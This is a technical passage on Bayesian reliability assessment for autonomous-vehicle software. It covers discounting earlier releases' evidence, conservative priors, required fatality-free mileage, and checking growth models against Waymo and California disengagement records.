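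Some evidence suggests that old rates help in practice. *Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* (Rana, Staron and colleagues, 2014) compared eight growth models on 11 large projects from Ericsson, Volvo Cars and Saab. Using the growth rate from earlier projects improved the models' predictions of the final number of defects. The logistic and Gompertz models, which have S-shaped curves, did best.

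The best growth model for one release may not suit the next, though. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) compared nine models on 88 open-source projects and found that their performance changed when the data were split by release. This is a reason to keep the node for the choice of growth model in release 2 instead of fixing it at the model that fitted release 1.

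### How much weight release 1 should get

In release 1, testers found 40 of 50 planted defects, which gave a Beta(41, 11) distribution for the detection probability. Using this distribution unchanged for release 2 would treat those 50 defects as if the team had planted them in release 2. The 50 defects should count for less if the testers, the scenarios or the code have changed.

The power prior discounts old data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At 1 the old data count in full, and at 0 they have no effect. The likelihood of finding 40 defects and missing 10 is proportional to d⁴⁰(1 − d)¹⁰, where d is the detection probability. With a power of 0.5 it becomes d²⁰(1 − d)⁵, as if the testers had found 20 of 25 defects. Combining this with a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior gives Beta(21, 6) as the prior for release 2.

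The mean falls only from 0.79 to 0.78, but the 95% range widens from 0.67–0.89 to 0.61–0.91. The discount makes the old estimate less certain but does not correct it. If the team has a specific reason to expect a lower detection probability, such as that the surviving defects have already escaped detection once, it has to model that reason directly.

A hierarchical model estimates how much to discount earlier releases from how much the releases differ. It treats each release's detection probability as a draw from a common distribution, whose mean and spread are also uncertain. If earlier releases had similar detection probabilities, the spread is probably small and those releases are a good guide to the next one. The more they varied, the more weight the model gives to the new release's own results. The same approach works for defects per thousand lines of new code or the share of repairs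 that go wrong.

The two methods are closely related. Let v be the variance of the estimate from release 1 due to chance, and let s be the standard deviation of the true detection probabilities between releases. If release 1 is the only evidence about the common mean, the variance for release 2 is roughly v + 2s², because each release can differ from that mean. The equivalent power is therefore

v/(v + 2s²).

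If testing detects 40 of 50 planted defects, v is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032. A power of 0.5 then corresponds to s = 0.04, meaning detection probabilities typically differ from their mean by about 4 percentage points. If they typically differ by 10 points, the power should be about 0.14, so the 50 planted defects count as only 7.

This also shows a weakness of a fixed power. If the team had planted 200 defects in release 1, they would count as 100 with a power of 0.5, but as 40 in the hierarchical model with s = 0.04. In that model, no number of planted defects could count as more than 50, because even knowing release 1's detection probability exactly would leave uncertainty about how much release 2 differs.

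The invented team cannot estimate s, the spread between releases, from one earlier release. It needs a value from its other products, other companies or expert judgement, and it should try several. Once it has four or five releases with planted defects, its own data can start to replace those values. In *Cross-Project Defect Prediction Using a Credibility Theory Based Naive Bayes Classifier*, Poon, Bennin and colleagues (2017) instead reweight data from other projects using credibility theory, which comes from insurance.

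A discount is easiest to defend when it reflects recorded changes. If the same people run the same scenarios on the same kind of code, release 1's detection probability should get a lot of weight. If a new team wrote the 4,000 lines, release 1's defects per thousand lines should get less. The same power need not apply to everything. The team should choose its discounts before it sees release 2's results, or it will be tempted to keep the old data that make the release look good.

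### When release 2 disagrees with the prior

Suppose the team plants 20 defects in release 2 and the testers find only 10. To check whether this conflicts with the prior, the team can calculate the prior probability of finding 10 or fewer. The table gives this probability for four powers, along with the mean detection probability after the new result.

| Power | Prior | Chance of finding 10 or fewer | Mean afterwards |
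|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(41, 11) | 1.3% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Beta(21, 6) | 2.9% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | Beta(9, 3) | 8.6% | 0.59 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 52% | 0.50 |

With the old data at full weight, the result had about a 1 in 76 chance of occurring, which is a good reason to doubt that release 1's testing still applies. Anyone who looks only at the posterior will miss this conflict. The posterior mean of 0.71 lies between the old result and the new one and describes neither well.

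A Bayesian network can show the conflict with a node for whether release 1's testing still applies. If it does, the prior is Beta(41, 11), and if it doesn't, the prior is Beta(1, 1). Suppose the team gives each possibility a 50% probability. Finding 10 of the 20 planted defects lowers the probability that release 1's testing still applies to 15%, and the mean detection probability becomes 0.53. Finding 16 would have raised the probability that the testing still applies to 80%. In effect, the discount depends on how well the two releases agree, although the starting 50% is still a judgement.

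The number of native defects found can also conflict with the prior, but the total doesn't show which part of the estimate is wrong. The team expected to find about 58, including 5 survivors from release 1. Suppose it finds 85. If it traces each one through the version-control system, as Shi and colleagues did, and only 6 are inherited, then the new code has more defects than expected. The 79 newer defects would be 80% of about 99, so about 20 of those would remain, along with 18 survivors, for a total of 38.

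If 30 of the 85 are inherited, a different part of the prior is wrong, because the accounting allowed for only 24 survivors. Littlewood's model allowed for 96 and predicted that testing would find about 32 of them. The team would then have to revisit its estimate for release 1, and 60 or more undetected survivors would be more plausible than the original 24.

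## Using an earlier release's safe driving as evidence for the next

Release 1 has a driving record as well as a defect log. If it has driven for a year without a dangerous failure, its rate of dangerous failures is probably low, however many defects it still contains. That record should also be some evidence that release 2 is safe, but release 2 is different software. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only when the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though a little less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

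### Releases as members of a family

One approach treats a developer's products as a family. In *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, Littlewood and Wright (1996) did this with a hierarchical model like the one for detection probabilities, but for each product's probability of failing on a demand.

Littlewood and Wright used a beta distribution for the family, with uncertain parameters a and b. They then supposed that three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. The table gives the chance that a fourth product will do the same, for three of the priors they tried.

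| Prior for the family | No records | Three predecessors' records | Its own record of 10 million | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with an average failure probability of 0.24 | 6% | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| Family average certainly below 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| Family distribution almost exactly known | 87% | 87% | 99% | 99% |

In the top two rows, 30 million perfect demands on other products are much weaker evidence than 10 million on the product itself. The predecessors ran for a long time, but there are only three of them, and three good products can't rule out a bad fourth. Littlewood and Wright suspect that, with m perfect predecessors, the chance that a new product survives as long as they did tends towards m/(m + 1). That chance would be 90% with nine predecessors and 99% with 99.

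A rough calculation supports this. When a is small, a product's chance of surviving n demands is about n^(−a). If all values of a are equally likely beforehand, averaging over them gives

chance of survival ≈ [1/((m + 1) ln n)] / [1/(m ln n)] = m/(m + 1).

The n cancels, so giving every predecessor a longer record makes the team no more confident that the new product will match it.

In the bottom row, the three predecessors add no information because the assessor already knows how much the family varies. Predecessors are most useful as a supplement to the product's own record. In the top row, their records lower the estimated chance of a failure in the next 10 million demands from 4% to 1%.

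The model also requires that the assessor initially have no reason to expect one product to be more reliable than another. This assumption suits separate products better than two releases of one planner. Release 2 shares most of its code with release 1, and the team may have good reasons to think it is more reliable.

### Why the old release's distribution is not a cautious prior

Suppose the team is certain that release 2 is at least as reliable as release 1. It could use its probability distribution for release 1's failure rate as the prior for release 2. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that this approach becomes optimistic once release 2 has passed some tests, even though it looks cautious because it gives release 2 no credit for any improvement.

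In an invented example, release 1 fails on either 1 trip in 100 or 1 trip in 10,000, and the team thinks these rates are equally likely. The team starts with the same distribution for release 2, which then completes 1,000 trips without a failure. Software that fails on 1 trip in 100 would have a 0.004% chance of completing that many trips without a failure, so the team can practically rule out that rate. The expected failure probability for release 2 falls to about 1 in 10,000.

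Now suppose that the changes would have made a bad release 1 ten times better, so that it fails on 1 trip in 1,000, but would have left a good one unchanged. Release 2 is then never worse than the team assumed and may be much better. However, a bad release 2 is also harder to recognise, because software that fails on 1 trip in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a failure. After the test, the team should still give that failure rate a probability of 29%, and the expected failure probability is 3.6 in 10,000.

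Littlewood and colleagues worked out the general form of the least favourable case. In this case, release 2 is no better than release 1 if release 1 is very reliable, but if release 1 is less reliable, release 2 has improved just enough to have a good chance of passing the tests. The table shows the expected failures per million demands in this case when release 1's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000.

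| Demands the new system has passed | Old distribution reused as the prior | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

After 1,000 demands the shortcut is only slightly optimistic, but after 100,000 its estimate is about a third of the worst case. The shortcut is therefore most misleading in long tests, which vehicles need because their failure rate must be extremely low.

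In the last column, the estimate cannot fall below 86 failures per million, however many demands the new system passes. The old system had a 10% chance of being better than that, and the stated beliefs allow the assessor's 10% doubt about the improvement to apply in exactly those cases. Littlewood and colleagues show that this lower limit disappears if the old system might have been perfect, with a probability greater than the doubt about the improvement. An assessor might argue this for a vehicle's fallback, if it is simple enough, but hardly for a planner with an estimated 30 defects.

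### Conservative Bayesian inference and the miles it requires

These worst cases come from conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion. The assessor doesn't have to choose a complete distribution, whose shape would add beliefs that nobody can justify.

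Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used the method to ask how far a vehicle must drive without a fatality to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. For human drivers, they used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

The classical calculation, which they take from a study by the RAND Corporation, uses no prior beliefs. It finds the mileage at which a vehicle with exactly the human rate, p, would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a fatality:

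(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 275 million miles.

The conservative Bayesian calculation starts with an engineering goal, ε, which Zhao and colleagues set a hundred times lower than the human rate. The assessor gives a probability θ that the vehicle meets the goal and makes no other assumption about how the probability is spread, apart from a tiny lower limit on the rate. When the vehicle has had no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal and everything else just above the human rate. A vehicle much worse than that would probably have had a fatality by now. Bayes' theorem then gives

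n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε),

where 19 is the odds equivalent of 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Fatality-free miles required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs about as many miles as the classical calculation requires. An assessor who starts at 90% needs only enough miles to reach 95%, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. "95% confidence" also has a different meaning in each method. The classical figure describes how often a vehicle at the human rate would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

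A single fatality raises the classical requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, but by Zhao and colleagues' formula it raises the requirement with 90% prior confidence from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no vehicle can have a fatality rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. After a fatality, the least favourable prior puts the good vehicles at that limit, where a fatality is extremely unlikely, so the fatality is very strong evidence that the vehicle isn't one of them. Raising the limit to 1 in 10¹² miles would reduce the requirement to about 920 million. The assessor should justify the chosen limit in advance, because it hardly affects the requirement before a fatality but affects it greatly afterwards.

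Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the least favourable prior also depends on which quantity is being predicted. After a million fatality-free miles, the prior behind the table gives an expected rate of 1.2 fatalities per billion miles, but another prior consistent with the same stated beliefs gives 39 per billion, more than three times the human rate. A builder who puts the two-point prior into a Bayesian network and uses it to predict a different quantity may get an optimistic answer from an assumption that looks conservative, so each quantity needs its own worst-case calculation.

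### Where 90% prior confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simulation, or from the vehicle's safety subsystems. A monitor that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop can be much simpler than the software it watches. If it contains no learned components, engineers can verify it with established methods. Zhao and colleagues would start with the share of similar systems that passed similar verification and turned out to have no safety defects after years of use, then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

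Using an earlier release's safe driving as evidence for the next is reasonable in principle, but the goal is one fatality in about 9 billion miles. Road testing can't provide prior confidence in a rate that low, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding strong enough support for that confidence is an unsolved problem.

The defect network can't supply it either. The growth models gave release 1's planner a failure rate of about 0.05 per hour, which at 30 miles per hour is one failure every 600 miles. If the rate were the same on the road, meeting the goal would require that no more than about one in 15 million of those failures lead to a death. Most of the planner's failures may be harmless, and the monitor may catch nearly all the rest, but someone has to show that. The argument would depend much more on the monitor than on whether the planner has 30 defects or 60.

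### Carrying the miles across a change

The 69 million miles are for a vehicle that stays the same throughout. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a vehicle that changes. They kept the 90% prior confidence that the old version meets the goal and added a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, the new one needs the following mileage of its own to support the same claim:

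| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the comparison therefore adds 19 million miles to the requirement, and a 20% doubt makes the requirement higher than it was for the old version. It can be higher despite the additional evidence because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but has no such direct belief about the new one. Being 90% sure of the old version and 80% sure of the comparison guarantees only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence in the new version itself could ignore the old one and require 69 million miles.

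Even an 80% probability that release 2 of the invented program is no worse than release 1 would be hard to defend. The team expects release 2's planner to have 32 defects left after testing, 19 of them old, compared with 30 in release 1. It therefore expects 11 fewer old defects and 13 new ones, and it doesn't know which set would cause more dangerous failures. A probability close to 50% would fit these estimates. With 50%, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 300 million miles from the new version, more than the classical calculation requires without a prior. A team that claims 99% while its own network predicts a similar number of defects in both releases ought to explain the discrepancy.

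More miles on the old version help only up to a point. With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no miles of its own if the old one has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a fatality. Beyond 14 billion, the required mileage starts to rise again. The remaining 1% could be a case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one has a fatality rate just above that of human drivers. The longer the old version drives safely, the more probable it becomes that it is almost perfect, but the stated beliefs don't imply that the new one is too. No fleet will soon drive 14 billion miles on one version, but the effect shows that even with 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, more safe miles on the old one don't always strengthen the case for the new one.

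### What "no worse" means

The solution is to state more precisely why the new version should be better. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that would support different mathematical statements.

A developer might replace a system with one built to the same specification by better methods. The new system will usually be more reliable, but it could be unusually poor for the process that produced it, and the old one could be unusually good. If the old system turns out to be excellent, the new one is less likely to match it.

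If the only change in a new version is an added independent monitor, and the monitor works as intended, the new version will fail dangerously only in situations where the old one did too. It is then no less safe than the old version, however safe that was. Some doubt remains because additions to a system occasionally do harm. The developer's history of such changes gives an idea of how often.

The way the vehicle is used can also change. Suppose a planner fails on 1 in 10,000 unprotected turns and 1 in a million other manoeuvres. In a test where half the manoeuvres are unprotected turns, it fails about 50 times per million manoeuvres. In ordinary driving, where only 5% are, it fails about 6 times per million. A good record in the test would therefore be conservative evidence about the road, as long as the team is right about which situations are difficult. Littlewood and colleagues give the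 example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 because engineers wrongly believed its new environment would be no more demanding.

Salako and colleagues calculated how much confidence several such statements support. In one of their cases, the assessor is 90% sure that each version meets a goal of 1 fatality in 10 billion miles, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. By their formula, 75.5 million fatality-free miles on the old version support at least 92% confidence that the new version has fewer than 1 fatality per 100 million miles, before it has driven at all. This figure peaks at 94% with about 460 million old miles and then falls, reaching 89% at 7.5 billion. The old record therefore adds at most about four percentage points of confidence. If the assessor were less than 90% sure that the new version is no worse, a small increase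 in that confidence would not change the result.

They also tried stating the confidence in improvement separately for different ranges of the old version's failure rate. This limits how much of the doubt about improvement can be concentrated at the lowest failure rates, but very long records of safe driving by the old version still reduced confidence in the new one.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) makes a stronger assumption, called "unconditional improvement", under which more safe miles on the old version never count against the new one. The assumption is that the new version has the same probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Adding a monitor could justify this. Even if the old version proves to be excellent, the new one still has a probability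 φ of being at least as good.

They solved the case in which the old version's safe record is extremely long. The lowest confidence in the claim after the new version has driven n miles without a fatality is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This is the same as starting over with φ as the prior confidence that the new version meets the goal. The table uses the previous example's figures, with φ = 95%.

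| Fatality-free miles by the new version | Confidence from beliefs about the new version alone | Confidence with unconditional improvement and a very long old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 million | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| 200 million | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The old version's record roughly halves the remaining doubt at each stage. The gain in percentage points is largest immediately after the change, when the team has to decide whether to release the new version and has almost no miles on it. But no record for the old version, however long, can raise that initial confidence above φ. This result is also the limit as the old record grows, so a shorter record will give less.

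The assumption doesn't fit every update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers also change vehicles to improve performance, which doesn't necessarily make them safer. In the invented program, adding a check that blocks certain dangerous manoeuvres might satisfy the assumption, but rewriting a fifth of the planner wouldn't. If release 2 includes both changes, the assessor has to use the weaker assumption for the whole release, which is a reason to release safety improvements separately when possible.

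### Adding up miles from many versions

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is close to the 275 million miles in the classical calculation, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The calculation applies to miles driven without a fatality, so the assessor must first check Waymo's record of fatal crashes. Some of those crashes may have been another driver's fault, and the assessor should treat them the same way for Waymo as for human drivers. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle doesn't change, whereas Waymo's total spans many software versions.

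Even a perfect safety record becomes weaker evidence over a series of updates, because the doubts about each update add up. If each of ten updates has a 99% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the assessor can guarantee only 90% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the original. Suppose a fleet had driven 270 million miles without a fatality before these ten updates. With 90% prior confidence that the original version met the goal, Zhao and colleagues' formula would still require about 88 million miles from the latest version.

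In practice the miles are spread over all the versions, so miles driven on more recent versions should count for more. An assessor therefore needs the mileage for each version and a description of what changed. Discounting the older miles is not enough, because an update may have made the vehicle worse.

### Increasing use in stages

A developer can start with a few vehicles and use each period of safe driving to justify somewhat more driving, without establishing a vehicle's lifetime safety before its first trip. Researchers call this confidence bootstrapping. It relies on the chance of driving the next t miles without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues list estimating this chance among the uses of conservative Bayesian inference.

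Suppose there is a probability θ that the vehicle's rate of serious failures is low enough to ignore over the distances involved. Otherwise, the rate could be anything. After n miles without a serious failure, the chance of none in the next t miles is at least the smallest value, over all rates x, of

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−x(n + t))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−xn)].

A very high rate would already have shown itself, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure in the next t miles, so the worst rate is somewhere in between. With θ = 90%, the results are as follows:

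| Next stage, compared with the miles already driven | Greatest chance of a serious failure in that stage |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as far | 0.4% |
| As far again | 2.6% |
| Nine times as far | 7.1% |

These limits depend only on the ratio of t to n, so they apply equally after 10,000 miles and after 10 million. Without the prior belief, Littlewood's rule of thumb gives only about an even chance of driving as far again without a failure. Growing in small steps keeps the risk of each step low, and the total risk over all the steps can't exceed the original 10%.

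The first stage has no earlier miles to support it, so its risk could be the full 10%. That is a good reason to keep it short and use safety drivers, though their interventions make it harder to tell what the vehicle would have done alone. After an update, the team should go back to a smaller stage unless it can show that the new version is no worse. The same applies when the vehicle moves to a more difficult city.

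### When miles are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile or trip as an independent trial, but failures can come in clusters. A vehicle that misreads one set of roadworks will probably misread it again on the next trip, and may never fail on routes without roadworks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this with a model in which the chance that a trial fails depends on whether the previous one did.

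Suppose a system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 on average. If its failures are independent, it has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 demands in a row, so a clean test of that length is good evidence against that failure rate. If the average rate is the same but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next demand, the system has a 74% chance of passing, so the clean test is very weak evidence.

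Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They propose instead that the assessor state how probable it is that failures are correlated, then assume the worst case consistent with that probability. It would also help the invented team to record how many different routes, junctions and weather conditions release 1 has driven in, because ten thousand trips past the same roadworks may provide little more evidence than the first.

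## Checking growth models against road-test records

The growth models for release 1's planner all matched the 120 defects found, but one estimated that 30 remained and another estimated 120. Before using any of them as a prior, the team can test each model by fitting it to the early part of a failure record, forecasting the next failure, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The team then adds that failure to the data and repeats the process.

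*Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) suggests choosing a model by its forecasts for the program in question, rather than trying to decide which model is best in general. *Recalibrating software reliability models* (Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues, 1990) notes that no growth model can be trusted to predict accurately in all circumstances.

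### Scoring a series of forecasts

A growth model gives a probability distribution for the time to the next failure, so one outcome can rarely prove it wrong. A u-plot combines many outcomes. For each forecast, u is the probability that the model gave to a failure arriving as early as it did, or earlier. If the forecast was an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours and the failure came after 5, then

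u = 1 − exp(−5/20) = 0.22.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the u values will be below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. The u-plot shows the share of u values at or below each number from 0 to 1, so such forecasts produce a line close to the diagonal. A line above the diagonal means failures tended to come sooner than forecast, so the model was too optimistic, while a line below it means the model was too pessimistic.

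Recalibration uses the u-plot to correct the next forecast. If half of a model's past u values were below 0.3, a forecast 30% chance of failure by some time is corrected to about 50%, so that time becomes the corrected median. For an exponential forecast with a mean of 100 hours, this lowers the median from 69 hours to 36. If F(t) is the model's probability of a failure by time t and G is the line on the u-plot, the corrected probability is G(F(t)). The correction works only if the model keeps making the same kind of error.

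A model can have a good u-plot and still forecast badly, for example if it is too optimistic for half the record and too pessimistic for the other half. Brocklehurst and Littlewood (1992), in *New ways to get accurate reliability measures (software)*, therefore present a second test, the prequential likelihood ratio, which compares two models. "Prequential" means that each forecast uses only earlier data. For each failure, the test divides the probability density that model A gave to the observed failure time by the density that model B gave it, then multiplies these ratios together over the series.

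Suppose A always forecasts an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours, and B one with a mean of 30. The failures come after 15, 10 and 40 hours:

| Time to failure | A's density / B's density | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 10 hours | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| 40 hours | 0.77 | 1.14 |

If the product keeps rising over a long series, A forecasts better than B. Here the evidence is negligible. The product can also update the network's node for the choice of model: multiply the prior odds of A against B by it. An engineer who thought the two models equally likely would now give A a probability of 53%. The update is exact only if each forecast averages over the uncertainty in the model's parameters; using best estimates makes it approximate.

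Neither test checks a model's estimate of the number of defects left. Suppose release 1's testing had continued to 2,000 hours and failures had followed Littlewood's model. The testing would have found 160 defects and left 80. The best-fitting Goel–Okumoto model would put the number left at only 18, yet the likelihood ratio in favour of Littlewood's model would typically be less than 2. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimate of the remaining defects is right.

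### Fifty-one months of Waymo data

Zhao and colleagues applied these tests to Waymo's road-test records in the second half of their 2019 paper. The records list disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving. Either the vehicle or its human driver can initiate one. California requires companies that test on its public roads to report disengagements every year.

The data covered 51 months and 528 disengagements. Zhao and colleagues used PETERS, a set of software tools with eight growth models, and showed results for five: Goel–Okumoto, Duane, Musa–Okumoto, Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall. After each disengagement, every model forecast the median number of miles to the next one.

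Goel–Okumoto gave more optimistic forecasts than the other models, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall gave more pessimistic ones. The u-plots showed that most of the models were consistently biased in one direction and that Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration brought the forecasts closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most models, though it made Musa–Okumoto slightly too pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, the likelihood ratios favoured four recalibrated models, whose forecasts roughly agreed, over recalibrated Goel–Okumoto, which was still more optimistic. At the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

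The raw data contained only monthly totals of disengagements and miles. To get the distances between disengagements, Zhao and colleagues placed the events at random within each month, and repeated this to see how much it affected the results. There were about ten disengagements a month on average, so most of the 528 distances were partly artificial, and the real evidence was 51 monthly totals. Random placement also removes any clustering within a month, so the models may look better calibrated than they would with the true times.

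The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes software from before 2020, but the method is still useful, particularly to a team that logs the exact mileage of every event.

### Two analyses of the same California records

From December 2017, California's reports gave the date of each disengagement and each vehicle's monthly mileage. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues analysed the next two years of data for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled a vehicle's expected number of disengagements on a given day as its mileage that day multiplied by a rate per mile. This rate changes over time and is the same for all of a company's vehicles.

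They compared three formulas for the changing rate (Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a flexible curve called a spline, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A lower AIC is better, and the score falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. For Waymo, the three formulas scored between 2,769.7 and 2,770.6, too close to choose between them, while the spline scored 2,756.2. The spline also did much better for Pony AI and slightly better for Cruise. For Zoox, the best was a Musa–Okumoto model that had reduced to a constant rate. These scores measure how well each model fitted the two years as a whole, so they don't test its forecasts.

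Hong and colleagues also looked for vehicles that disengaged unusually often for their mileage. They found little sign of any, which supports using one rate for each company's fleet.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data in their September 2026 review, using monthly totals for each company. They assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month, and checked whether the monthly counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. The ratio of the observed variance to the Poisson variance was about two for Waymo and about three for Pony AI. To account for this extra variation, they multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio. The 95% ranges in the table are based on these adjusted standard errors.

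| | Waymo | Cruise | Pony AI | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 123 | 304 | 23 | 32 |
| Miles | 2.71 million | 1.28 million | 191,000 | 98,000 |
| Disengagements | 224 | 154 | 43 | 58 |
| Average per 1,000 miles | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.593 |
| Start and end rates per 1,000 miles, from Hong and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.05 | 10 to 0.1 | 0.6 throughout |
| Monthly change, from Pan and colleagues | −2.1% | −7.0% | −13.6% | +0.8% |
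| 95% range for the monthly change | −5% to +1% | −9% to −5% | −20% to −6% | −4% to +5% |

The two analyses agree that Cruise and Pony AI improved and that Zoox showed no clear change, but they differ on Waymo. Hong and colleagues describe its rate as falling by about half. Pan and colleagues give a range over 24 months from a 70% fall to a 30% rise, and recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. A builder who takes a prior from these records should use the wider uncertainty, because the extra month-to-month variation is real, though nobody has explained it. It might come from changes in routes or in the fleet.

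Pony AI's hundredfold improvement also needs cautious interpretation, because its high initial disengagement rate is based on very little driving. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove about ten miles a day.

The Gompertz curve for Waymo levels off at about 86, which is the total number of disengagements expected from one hypothetical vehicle that drives 1,000 miles every day forever. A growth curve's upper limit like this one is not a count of defects, because one defect could cause many disengagements.

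Anyone can repeat these analyses using DR-AIR, a free online repository of data on the reliability of AI systems. Zheng, Clark and colleagues set it up because companies keep most such data private, and they describe it in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). Each data set has its own folder with a description, and the numerical data are in spreadsheet files. Besides the disengagements, the repository covers collisions, reports of AI incidents, attacks on image classifiers, and a simulation of how errors spread through a vehicle's perception system.

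The disengagement files record the company, vehicle and date, along with each vehicle's monthly mileage. The collision data can be matched to mileage only for a whole company. Zheng and colleagues list no column for software version or road type, so no one can tell from the files whether a particular release made a vehicle better or worse. A team that wants to test this needs to record the version and road type in its own logs.

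### Why disengagements are weak evidence about defects

A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the software. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, because they don't trust the vehicle in unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. At other times, neither the driver nor the vehicle notices a dangerous situation and only luck prevents a crash, so the event is never recorded.

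Drivers can miss dangerous situations or take over unnecessarily, and the rates of both errors can change as the software improves. In an invented example, a vehicle gets into ten dangerous situations per 10,000 miles. Its driver catches nine and also takes over ten times unnecessarily, making 19 disengagements. After a year the driver trusts the vehicle more, catches only seven of the ten, and takes over unnecessarily five times. Disengagements fall by 37%, to 12, but the software is no safer, and the number of dangerous situations the driver misses rises from one to three. Zhao and colleagues also warn that treating the disengagement rate as a safety measure gives companies an incentive to reduce it without improving safety.

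As with defects found in testing, the disengagement rate can fall without any repairs, for example when driving moves from city streets to motorways. A growth model would then wrongly show the software improving.

Even a necessary disengagement may have a cause other than a defect in the planner, such as a perception error, a failed sensor, or another driver's behaviour, and several causes can combine. The network should therefore give disengagements their own node, separate from the node for defects found. Arrows should lead to it from the rate of dangerous situations, the test driver's alertness and trust in the system, and the mix of routes. Engineers can add a defect to the count once they have traced a disengagement to it.

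### From a good forecast to a prior

A growth model's past accuracy doesn't show that its forecasts will hold after the latest software change, a point Zhao and colleagues make about their own Waymo results. An update can greatly increase the failure rate, even after a long series of improvements, and the model will keep extrapolating the old trend until failures start to arrive early. If an update made disengagements ten times as frequent, the median distance between them would fall from about 7,500 miles to 750, and a fleet would probably detect the difference soon. But if a fatal failure went from once in 100 million miles to once in 10 million, the fleet might drive millions of miles before anyone had evidence of the change.

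A sound argument that every update makes the vehicle more reliable would solve this. Zhao and colleagues describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible", but suggest that testing each version in simulation before release, and rerunning a library of old tests, might help support one.

The network can include a node for whether the latest update increased the failure rate. Suppose the team has made 19 updates and has good evidence that none did. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 21. If a bad update would make failures ten times as frequent, the expected failure rate is 43% higher than the growth model's forecast. The forecast will usually be about right, but the network's prior now allows for a bad update, which is the possibility that matters most for safety.

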